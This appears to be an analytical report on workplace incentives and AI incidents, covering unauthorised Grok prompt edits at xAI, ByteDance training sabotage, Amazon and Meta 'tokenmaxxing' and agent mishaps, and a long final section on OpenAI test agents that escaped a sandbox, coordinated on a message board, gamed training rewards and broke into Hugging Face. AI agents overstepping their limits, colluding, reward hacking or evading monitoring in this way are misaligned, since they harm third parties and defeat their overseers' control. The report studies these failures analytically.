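xAI's own explanation for both edits is that one employee acted alone. The evidence for it is almost entirely the company's word. The hour of the May edit fits someone avoiding colleagues, but people at start-ups also work late. xAI did not publish an edit log or describe how the person got round the review. It also left open whether the same employee was responsible both times. A repeat by the same person would support the individual account, though it would raise the question of why xAI had let that person keep access. Two different people would suggest that something about the company made such edits likely.

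A second possibility is that somebody wanted to please Musk. The February edit shielded him from criticism, and the May edit promoted a claim he had often made. Newsday notes that he had also spent years criticising rival chatbots as "woke AI". An employee who knew this could have concluded that he would welcome an unrequested edit that matched his politics. Umphress and Bingham's work on unethical acts for an employer's benefit describes such behaviour, and Babuschkin's remark that the employee thought the change "would help" is consistent with this explanation.

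Both unauthorised political edits suited Musk, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that staff were trying to please him. If such an edit were equally likely to suit or annoy him, both would suit him a quarter of the time by chance. People outside xAI were also looking especially hard for edits that favoured him. Platformer notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration, which would be unlikely if staff were constantly adjusting it to please him.

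Some people suspected Musk of ordering the May edit. He owned the company, was born in South Africa and had been posting about the same subject that week, when white South Africans arrived in the United States as refugees. Those facts are reasons to ask him about it, not proof. Nobody has produced a message, a log or a witness linking him to either edit. xAI explicitly denied his involvement in February. Its May statement did not mention him, though calling the edit unauthorised implies that nobody with the power to approve it had done so. If Musk ordered the May edit, he would be the responsible principal and the statement would be false.

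The best-supported explanation is that xAI changed Grok quickly and reviewed the changes poorly. This explanation does not depend on anyone's motives, and much of the evidence for it comes from xAI itself. In February an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May someone got past a review process, and xAI then promised checks that a careful company would already have had. Nolan reports that xAI had built its latest model in record time. By May the company had missed its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework.

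But other developers also make quick, constant changes to their system prompts. Platformer cites a reviewer who found many small patches in the 17,000-word prompt of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Weak review also explains only how an edit could go live, much as poor supervision at Uber explains only why nobody stopped Vasquez from watching her show. Someone still had to want Grok to talk about "white genocide". Most likely, one person decided to make the edit and weak review let it through. The public evidence is too thin to say whether that person was trying to please Musk, shared his views or had some other reason.

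### The "rogue employee" as a company explanation

Reilly's CNN story, *A 'rogue employee' was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions*, attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI. But the only sentence it quotes with those words is from Grok's reply to xAI's statement on X, and that statement mentioned a modification but not the person behind it. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own prompts, and Grok probably had no information about the employee beyond what people were writing online. Readers of the headline could easily have believed that xAI had identified a culprit.

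Blaming one employee suits a company, but the accusation can also be true. What the company risked by making it helps to judge whether it is. ByteDance gave dates, a method and a motive, then sued the intern, who could contest the accusation in court. It recovered only a small part of the money it sought. A company inventing a culprit would be unlikely to expose its account to that kind of challenge. xAI named nobody, which may have protected the employee from harassment but also meant that nobody could contradict the company.

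ByteDance's public statement focused on what the intern had not damaged. By the company's own dates, the interference with colleagues' training may have lasted up to two months, but the statement did not explain how an intern had been able to do this for so long.

### The five questions

Tian must have known he was not allowed to disrupt other people's training, and he now accepts that he broke the rules. At xAI, the employee who made the February edit may not have known that anybody had to approve it. The employee who made the May edit probably did, because xAI said the person had circumvented a review, though a hurried engineer can bypass a review by using a tool that does not trigger it.

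There is no evidence that anyone at ByteDance ordered or approved the sabotage. At xAI, Babuschkin denied in February that the first edit had been ordered or approved, and there is no evidence either way about the May edit. His response to the first edit was mild enough to count as limited toleration, since he called it a newcomer's mistake and said the system had worked. Staff who read that could reasonably have thought that an unapproved edit would have few consequences for them.

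Nobody is known to have rewarded any of these acts. The NeurIPS award was for Tian's paper and came months after his dismissal. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, valuing it at about $200 million. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, he said on the podcast that the attention was certainly good for the business. He could not have counted on any of this in 2024, but other talented researchers may notice that the scandal did not end his career. xAI did not reply when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed the employee responsible for the May edit.

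Tian's claim about the new intern is the only suggestion that anyone else at ByteDance did the same. The nearest comparison is at another Beijing company, where an engineer surnamed Wang wiped 89 terabytes of AI data in 2024. Prosecutors concluded that he was making room for the models of an outsider who wanted to use the company's computers secretly. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. His case shows that computing power can tempt people elsewhere, but it is very slight evidence about ByteDance. At xAI there were two prompt edits within three months, by either one person or two.

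No similar sabotage at ByteDance has come to light since Tian left. This is what the individual account predicts, but such sabotage is so rare that a few years without another case are little evidence for it. At xAI, the conduct recurred in May. The company had reversed the February edit without announcing any new control over who could make one, so the recurrence shows what happened when xAI left the opportunity in place, but is little evidence of whether a serious fix would have worked. The July failure was of a different kind and doesn't count as a third breach.

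## Targets and rankings for AI use at Amazon and Meta

Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and employees at both Amazon and Meta could see rankings of how much AI their colleagues used. Some of them inflated their totals with pointless work, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Nobody has produced a numerical target that could explain xAI's prompt edits or the sabotage at ByteDance.

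AI agents were involved in an outage at Amazon in December 2025 and a data exposure at Meta in March 2026. The rankings are to blame for these incidents only if they changed how people worked, the new behaviour included unauthorised or dangerous acts, and those acts caused the harm. There is good evidence for the first of these conditions, but much less for the other two.

### Amazon's target and rankings

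Amazon's engineers felt pressure to use AI before anyone ranked them on it. Jacobs relays New York Times interviews from 2025 in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. Engineers said that using AI was officially optional but that they needed it to meet output goals, which affected their performance reviews. Some teams had half as many developers as before and still had to deliver the same amount of code.

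In early 2026 Amazon began tracking employees' token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Officially, the figures played no part in performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several employees worried managers watched the figures anyway. One employee told the Financial Times that tracking usage "creates perverse incentives".

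That spring Amazon also rolled out MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents that connect to workplace software and carry out tasks for an employee, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). The agents can sort email, use the messaging service Slack and trigger code deployments, which put new code into a running system. One employee said, "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage."

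One of the rankings, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's platform for writing software with AI. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, using computing capacity that Amazon paid for. Amazon closed it in May 2026, according to *Amazon discourages employees from 'tokenmaxxing' as AI usage drives up costs* (The Indian Express, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". The company said Kirorank had never been a formal or approved tool, but the 80 per cent target was official.

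Amazon then adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as counting AI-assisted code that ships. This should reduce waste, because throwaway work no longer counts. But it also gives engineers who want a higher score a reason to put more AI-written code into live systems, where a mistake does more damage than a wasted token. Tilo describes the measure as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, so the measure may include some check on quality.

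### The October 2026 guidance

Amazon circulated new guidance to its software engineers in September 2026 and published it on 27 October. In it, senior engineers called token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics, and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. They still thought it appropriate for engineers to use these numbers, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance.

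They defended the numbers by saying that these had correlated well with the results that matter, and that people who were not adopting AI were falling behind. But the correlation may exist because productive engineers find more uses for AI, and it could weaken once people inflate their figures. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that higher token use at the company had not yet led to useful consumer features. Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for one AI coding tool by April.

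Amazon advised managers to look at teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they were not using AI effectively, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use was producing matching gains. It also told engineers that work which does not benefit from current tools is "a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons and raise them with their manager. This sensibly encourages honesty, but an engineer with a low number still has to explain it, while one near the average does not, so people have a reason to avoid low numbers. Tilo notes that the guidance does not mention whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

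### Claudeonomics at Meta

A single employee created Meta's best-known ranking, Claudeonomics. Named after Anthropic's Claude models, it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

The ranking became public on 6 April 2026 and went offline two days later. According to a notice on the page, it was taken down because its data had leaked. Meta said that the employee had removed it voluntarily, without being asked by the company. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, writes instead that Meta abolished the ranking after a backlash on social media. He confirmed that it was gone but offers no evidence about who decided to remove it.

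Nobody in authority is known to have ordered Claudeonomics, but Meta's leaders were encouraging the same behaviour. In 2025 Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. In January the company changed its performance reviews so that the best performers could earn bonuses of more than 200 per cent. It also ran an official dashboard of token use for software engineers. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Bosworth said to "keep doing it" with "no limit".

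Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for 281 billion of them over that period. Munis has caused confusion by writing that this person "averaged" 281 billion tokens, which could be taken to mean per day. However, Munis estimates the cost at more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens, which matches the $1.405 million that 281 billion tokens would cost in total. If the figure were daily, the 30-day bill would have been about $42 million, and one person would have accounted for 14 per cent of the company's use. SemiAnalysis (2026) and Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026) also treat it as a monthly total.

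Even over a month, 281 billion tokens is about 400 times the average for a Meta employee. That is roughly 108,000 tokens a second, day and night, far more than anyone could read, so agents running unattended probably used most of them.

### Did AI use affect Meta's layoffs?

In May 2026 Meta announced nearly 8,000 job cuts, about a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 employees sued. They alleged that Meta had relied on AI tools that measured productivity and token use, and that it had made AI adoption part of performance reviews. They also said the tracking continued while people were on sick or parental leave, which lowered their scores and could have affected who was laid off.

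Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that Meta denied wrongdoing and said people had made the decisions. A federal judge refused the employees' request for an emergency halt to the layoffs, and their claim was awaiting arbitration in July. The refusal is weak evidence against the claim, because a judge can deny an emergency order without deciding whether the allegations are true.

The employees may have been right about the official metrics, but nothing published suggests that managers used Claudeonomics to choose whom to dismiss. What staff believed matters more for the effect on behaviour, because someone who thinks she could lose her job over a low number has a strong reason to raise it, even if her managers never look at it.

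### How people changed their behaviour

Gergely gives the most detailed account of tokenmaxxing, from engineers at several companies. One at Microsoft said he asked an AI tool questions already answered in the documentation, although this was ten times slower than looking them up. He also had it build prototypes of features he never intended to work on, then threw them away. He was fairly new and worried about his job, and he did this to keep managers from thinking he used "too little AI", not to top the ranking.

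At Salesforce, a widget on engineers' computers showed how much they had spent on AI and the minimum the company expected. One week the minimum was $100 for one tool and $70 for another. Some engineers looked up their colleagues' spending so they could stay slightly above average, and asked the tools to build things unrelated to their jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift, because tokens are easier to count than useful work.

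These accounts are anonymous and do not show what share of staff did the same. Much of the growth in AI use was surely genuine, because the tools improved. But Amazon's warnings to staff are good evidence that the rankings distorted behaviour there, because the company had no reason to invent a problem that made its management look foolish.

A long-serving engineer at Meta suspected that the company had always wanted the extra AI use that came from staff running up their totals, because records of staff working with AI could help train its next coding model. He offered no proof.

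### Wasteful, but rarely forbidden

Most of this behaviour seems to have broken no rule. Amazon had set no cap on tokens, Bosworth had told people there was no limit, and Salesforce's engineers could exceed their monthly maximum by pressing a button. The behaviour was also not very dangerous, because someone who asks an unnecessary question or discards a prototype wastes money and electricity but does not touch a live system.

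Unnecessary tasks are riskier when agents have more access. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 engineers each give agents 20 unnecessary tasks a week, and that one task in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. The chance of at least one serious failure in a given week would be about 18 per cent, even if no engineer broke a rule or had a bad motive. However, people who want to inflate a count can choose harmless tasks, and no published account describes a MeshClaw agent deploying bad code while its owner was trying to use more tokens.

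The closest thing to such an account comes from a developer at Meta, who told Gergely that careless AI-generated code appeared to have caused some "SEVs", Meta's term for incidents graded by severity. It seemed to him that a developer behind one of them cared more about producing huge amounts of code than about quality. If he was right, a metric may have led to carelessness and then to harm. But this is one anonymous person's impression of a colleague's motives, with no date or incident report to check it against. Writing careless code is also not an unauthorised action if the code went through the usual review.

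### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 a service run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had caused the failure by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on (the software and settings on which the service ran).

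Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also told the Financial Times, whose article is reposted as *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made this mistake but points out that an AI agent made it. Amazon's public replies don't include error rates for people and agents doing similar work, which would be needed to settle the argument.

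The engineer's access is clearer. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed sign-off from two people before pushing changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take.

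The public accounts do not state whether the engineer approved the deletion, had turned off the request for authorisation, or knew that two people should have signed off. "User error" could describe an engineer who knowingly used the extra permissions to avoid the second signature, and so acted without authorisation. It could also describe one who did not know the account was set up wrongly and made a mistake, in which case whoever set it up shares the blame.

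Amazon's remedy is some evidence that the user made an honest mistake. Among other safeguards, the company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It probably would not have needed this if a working control had already required a second person's approval. Amazon publicly blamed a user, but it changed the rules for everyone with that access, which suggests that another engineer could easily have done the same.

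The harm was small. Amazon said the interruption affected no computing, storage or database services and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. The Financial Times noted that a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier had been far more severe, taking many customers' apps and websites offline. Deleting a live environment is still a high-risk action, because the same excess permissions on a more important service could have led to much greater damage.

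The token rankings cannot explain the outage, because Amazon introduced them afterwards, in 2026. MeshClaw also came after the outage. Gizmodo reports that Amazon was already steering its engineers towards Kiro and away from rival tools, so they were under some pressure to use it. But nobody has claimed that the engineer used Kiro to meet a target.

### Meta's data exposure in March 2026

Meta's incident began when an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a routine technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent published its answer without the engineer's approval. The Information broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report. TechYes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026), a copy of The Verge's article, adds that the answer was meant only for the engineer who had requested it.

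The answer was wrong, and the colleague followed it. For about two hours, Meta engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta graded the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Reportedly, there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access, and a Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled".

Both employees seem to have stayed within their permissions. The engineer was using a tool that Meta provided, and the agent had the access it needed to post on the forum. The colleague must have had enough access to change who could see the data, since following the advice did change it. None of the reports mentions a required approval that either employee skipped. The agent acted without approval, but it was not a member of staff, so this dangerous incident does not count as an unauthorised action in the sense used here.

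Meta's spokesperson told The Guardian (2026) that a human could also give erroneous advice. That is true, but it doesn't explain why one bad answer on a forum was enough to expose so much data. An employee said other security problems made the incident more severe, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

Meta's "core expectation" of AI-driven impact was already in force by March, so the company's metrics could have influenced the engineer. But using an agent to help a colleague with a technical question is ordinary. Nobody has suggested that the engineer did it to raise a token count, and one question would barely have changed the count.

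### A company that doubled its output

Two incidents cannot show whether a target makes a company less safe overall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

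He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate from this comparison was that AI increased output 1.46-fold.

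Developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. This metric may have been harder to inflate than token use because a pull request has to pass some form of check before it can be merged, while anyone can use up tokens alone.

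Code quality did not visibly collapse either. Engineers usually revert (undo) a change because it has caused a problem, and the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. This is the best evidence against the idea that an ambitious target for AI-assisted output must lead to harm.

### What revert rates miss

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

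Suppose the company started with 1,000 pull requests a month and ended with 3,100. At these shares, the number that no human had reviewed would have risen from 110 to about 990. The number that reviewers commented on would have risen from 390 to about 650, a much smaller increase than the growth in pull requests.

The company authorised most of the decline in human review. Late in the period, it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Its managers were entitled to accept less human checking, as OpenAI's leaders were when they set GPT-4o's release date.

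Engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best way to deal with it, so the revert rate can be low even when many changes have faults. The rate does not count hidden security flaws or faults that engineers repair with a further change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes corrected old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers who had merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. They also acknowledge that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or code that has become harder to maintain.

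Rare disasters hardly affect the rate. Two catastrophic changes among 20,000 would add 0.01 percentage points to it, if somebody reverted them. An outage like the one at AWS might not affect it at all, because reverting code does not restore an environment that an agent has deleted. The study by He and colleagues therefore gives good evidence that quality did not suddenly fall, but very little about high-risk actions. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, so other companies may have found the target harder to meet.

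AI developers may have fewer problems with human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people may have caused it.

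### The five questions

The answers differ for tokenmaxxing and the two incidents, which is a good reason not to treat them as one case.

| | Tokenmaxxing | Kiro outage | Meta data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person know of a rule? | No known rule forbade it | Unclear: two people normally had to sign off | No report of a broken rule |
| Did anyone in authority order or tolerate the act? | Leaders urged heavy use of AI | Amazon promoted Kiro, but nobody is known to have approved the deletion | Meta provided the agent, but nobody approved its reply |
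| Was it rewarded? | With rank and titles; any effect on jobs is disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Did others do it? | Yes, at several companies | The Financial Times reported a second incident | No similar case reported |
| Did it recur after a fix? | Unclear | No repeat confirmed | Unknown |

The second incident at Amazon is hard to assess. The company told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its public statement then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could both be true, and together they suggest that something did go wrong twice. The Financial Times later reported that Amazon was convening engineers to examine a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools. It is unclear whether any of these outages occurred after Amazon made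 peer review mandatory.

Amazon closed Kirorank in May but was still warning engineers about tokenmaxxing in September. Either some people had carried on or managers feared they would. Neither would be surprising, since the company was still interested in usage figures. Shopify went further. It renamed the token leaderboard it had created in 2025 a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also asks the heaviest users what they are working on. He told Gergely that the cut-offs had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems, though he was describing his own policy.

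## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In the Amazon and Meta incidents, each AI agent was working for a particular engineer. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face over three days, and nobody at OpenAI knew until a week later. The break-in itself, like the reply that Meta's agent posted, does not count as an unauthorised action by staff. Whether the individual or the incentive account fits better depends on what people at OpenAI had decided beforehand and whether any of them broke a rule.

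OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Agents left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

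### Turning off the safeguards

OpenAI turned the safeguards off deliberately. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would spoil this kind of test, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI needs to know the most a model could do before it can choose safeguards for the public version. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the testing "routine", which suggests it was standing practice more than something specially permitted. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved it in its published accounts.

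Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing the attack as an AI agent acting on its own takes some of the blame off the company, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards. Talk of a "rogue AI" could shift blame for people's decisions onto software. This would be the reverse of what happened at Uber, where a person took much of the blame for a failure of both people and software.

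Cools also argued that the system had followed specific instructions, which is doubtful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model generates as it works. In one extract, an agent wrote that the instructions covered the test's target and not Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way for the agents to do what OpenAI had asked. However, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

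OpenAI's decision not to monitor these tests is harder to defend than its decision about filters. It already had software that checked models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents. Monitoring would have had little effect on the test results, because it does not stop a model from attempting a task.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Even a less sensitive system would have had plenty to detect, because the agents often described their actions explicitly in their reasoning.

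### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack, and its staff acted on some of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
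| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal software service | Security staff found that agents had gained control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The service was running again with new restrictions | Staff resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
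| 19 to 21 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests, connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

The advice of 27 June comes closest to a single person's error. The on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, and they let the test continue. Their decision may have been understandable, because a test of hacking skill is likely to set off security alarms even when it is going well, and an alarm can therefore look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI has not published what the staff were thinking or what guidance they had.

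By 7 July the evidence was much stronger, because security staff had found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a service inside the company. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the supplier about one of them, but they treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. The agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Another team had seen an agent using it in late May, but by OpenAI's account the leaders making the decision in July never received that warning. This differs from the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers saw damage repeatedly and got used to it. The advice of 27 June looks more like normalisation, because staff saw agents overstepping their limits and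 judged it acceptable.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter article. The report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The article says that they "should" have, which is close to admitting a mistake. Neither account names the people who received the signals.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

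### Did any employee break a rule?

No published evidence shows that an employee broke a rule. The staff who ran the test and the on-call staff who gave advice were doing their normal jobs, and OpenAI does not claim that anybody lacked the authority to restart the tests on 7 July. On this evidence, the decisions resemble Uber's removal of the second operator, which was dangerous but authorised.

Staff may have had few rules to break. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. This suggests that not everyone had understood these points before. If nobody had settled who was responsible for stopping a test, the fault lies mainly with the managers who should have settled it.

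OpenAI's leaders may have breached the company's own policy. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved may have reached a level of danger at which the policy required OpenAI to pause their development. If so, the duty to pause fell on executives, not on the staff who ran the test. OpenAI had shut down the family of research models by 23 July, three days after it linked them to the attack, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. The warnings in late May and June raise the question of whether it should have acted sooner, which depends on when its leaders had enough evidence that the model had reached that level.

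The lack of a named culprit is weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI wrote mainly about technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how staff had responded to the warnings. It also had legal reasons to be careful. Outside lawyers took part in its response, and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted them with the investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week.

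### What the outside reviewers could not examine

METR and Redwood Research carried out the only independent review and wrote a joint report. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

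Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, all about the models, the agents' behaviour or the test. It excluded whether the safeguards were effective, how OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes would work. It also excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The review therefore covered almost none of the human decisions that matter most to the two accounts.

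METR obtained interviews and most of the relevant records, but it could not run the model most responsible for the attack. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers also had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. According to The Decoder, the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs includes running every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

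OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The reviewers stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

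The records were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. The reviewers found that these agents made errors and were often too charitable towards the agents they were describing. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The review is still good evidence about the scale and aims of the attack, but it cannot show whether anyone on OpenAI's staff was at fault.

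Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked on the company's side of the investigation, according to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a kind of incentive, the rewards used in training. The company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. During training, some models got high scores in unintended ways. One was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. Training rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely.

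OpenAI's training problem resembles the mistake Kerr described, of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model. The company says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that technical problems and the scale of its training make it hard to guarantee that models can solve every task as intended.

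The test made matters worse. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were about 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

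OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its public products allow, to find the limit of what they could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. Hudson and colleagues similarly found that people on oil platforms break rules when they cannot do the job within them. Letting agents report a task as impossible without losing points might have prevented much of the trouble.

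The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they assumed it would check whether they had found the answers legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

These findings support critics who blame the design of the test more than increasingly dangerous AI. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, said the break-in resulted from a test that "went awry" and contrasted this with alarmed news coverage, some of which mentioned *The Terminator*. An expert who spoke to Scientific American called it "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the system get so far. But a badly designed test is only dangerous if the models taking it can do serious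 damage. The same 198 tasks would have been harmless a few years earlier, when no model could have broken out of the sandbox.

### Did pressure to ship products play a part?

A flawed test doesn't explain why OpenAI left these tests unmonitored or restarted them so soon. A few days after the company disclosed the incident, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do (Forlini, 2026). This helps explain why staff underestimated the agents in May. It is less convincing for 7 July, because by then staff had already seen what the agents could do.

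David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company works by trial and error and repairs its safeguards after each problem, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports this argument and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought changing this approach from the inside was nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

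Robinson's description fits the events of early July well. Staff found a weakness, repaired it and restarted the tests, and the agents then found another. He had spent three and a half years at the company, so he knew its habits first-hand. But he was describing a general culture, and neither summary of his essay suggests that he witnessed the decisions about this test. A habit of trial and error also doesn't prove commercial pressure, because researchers with no product to sell often work the same way.

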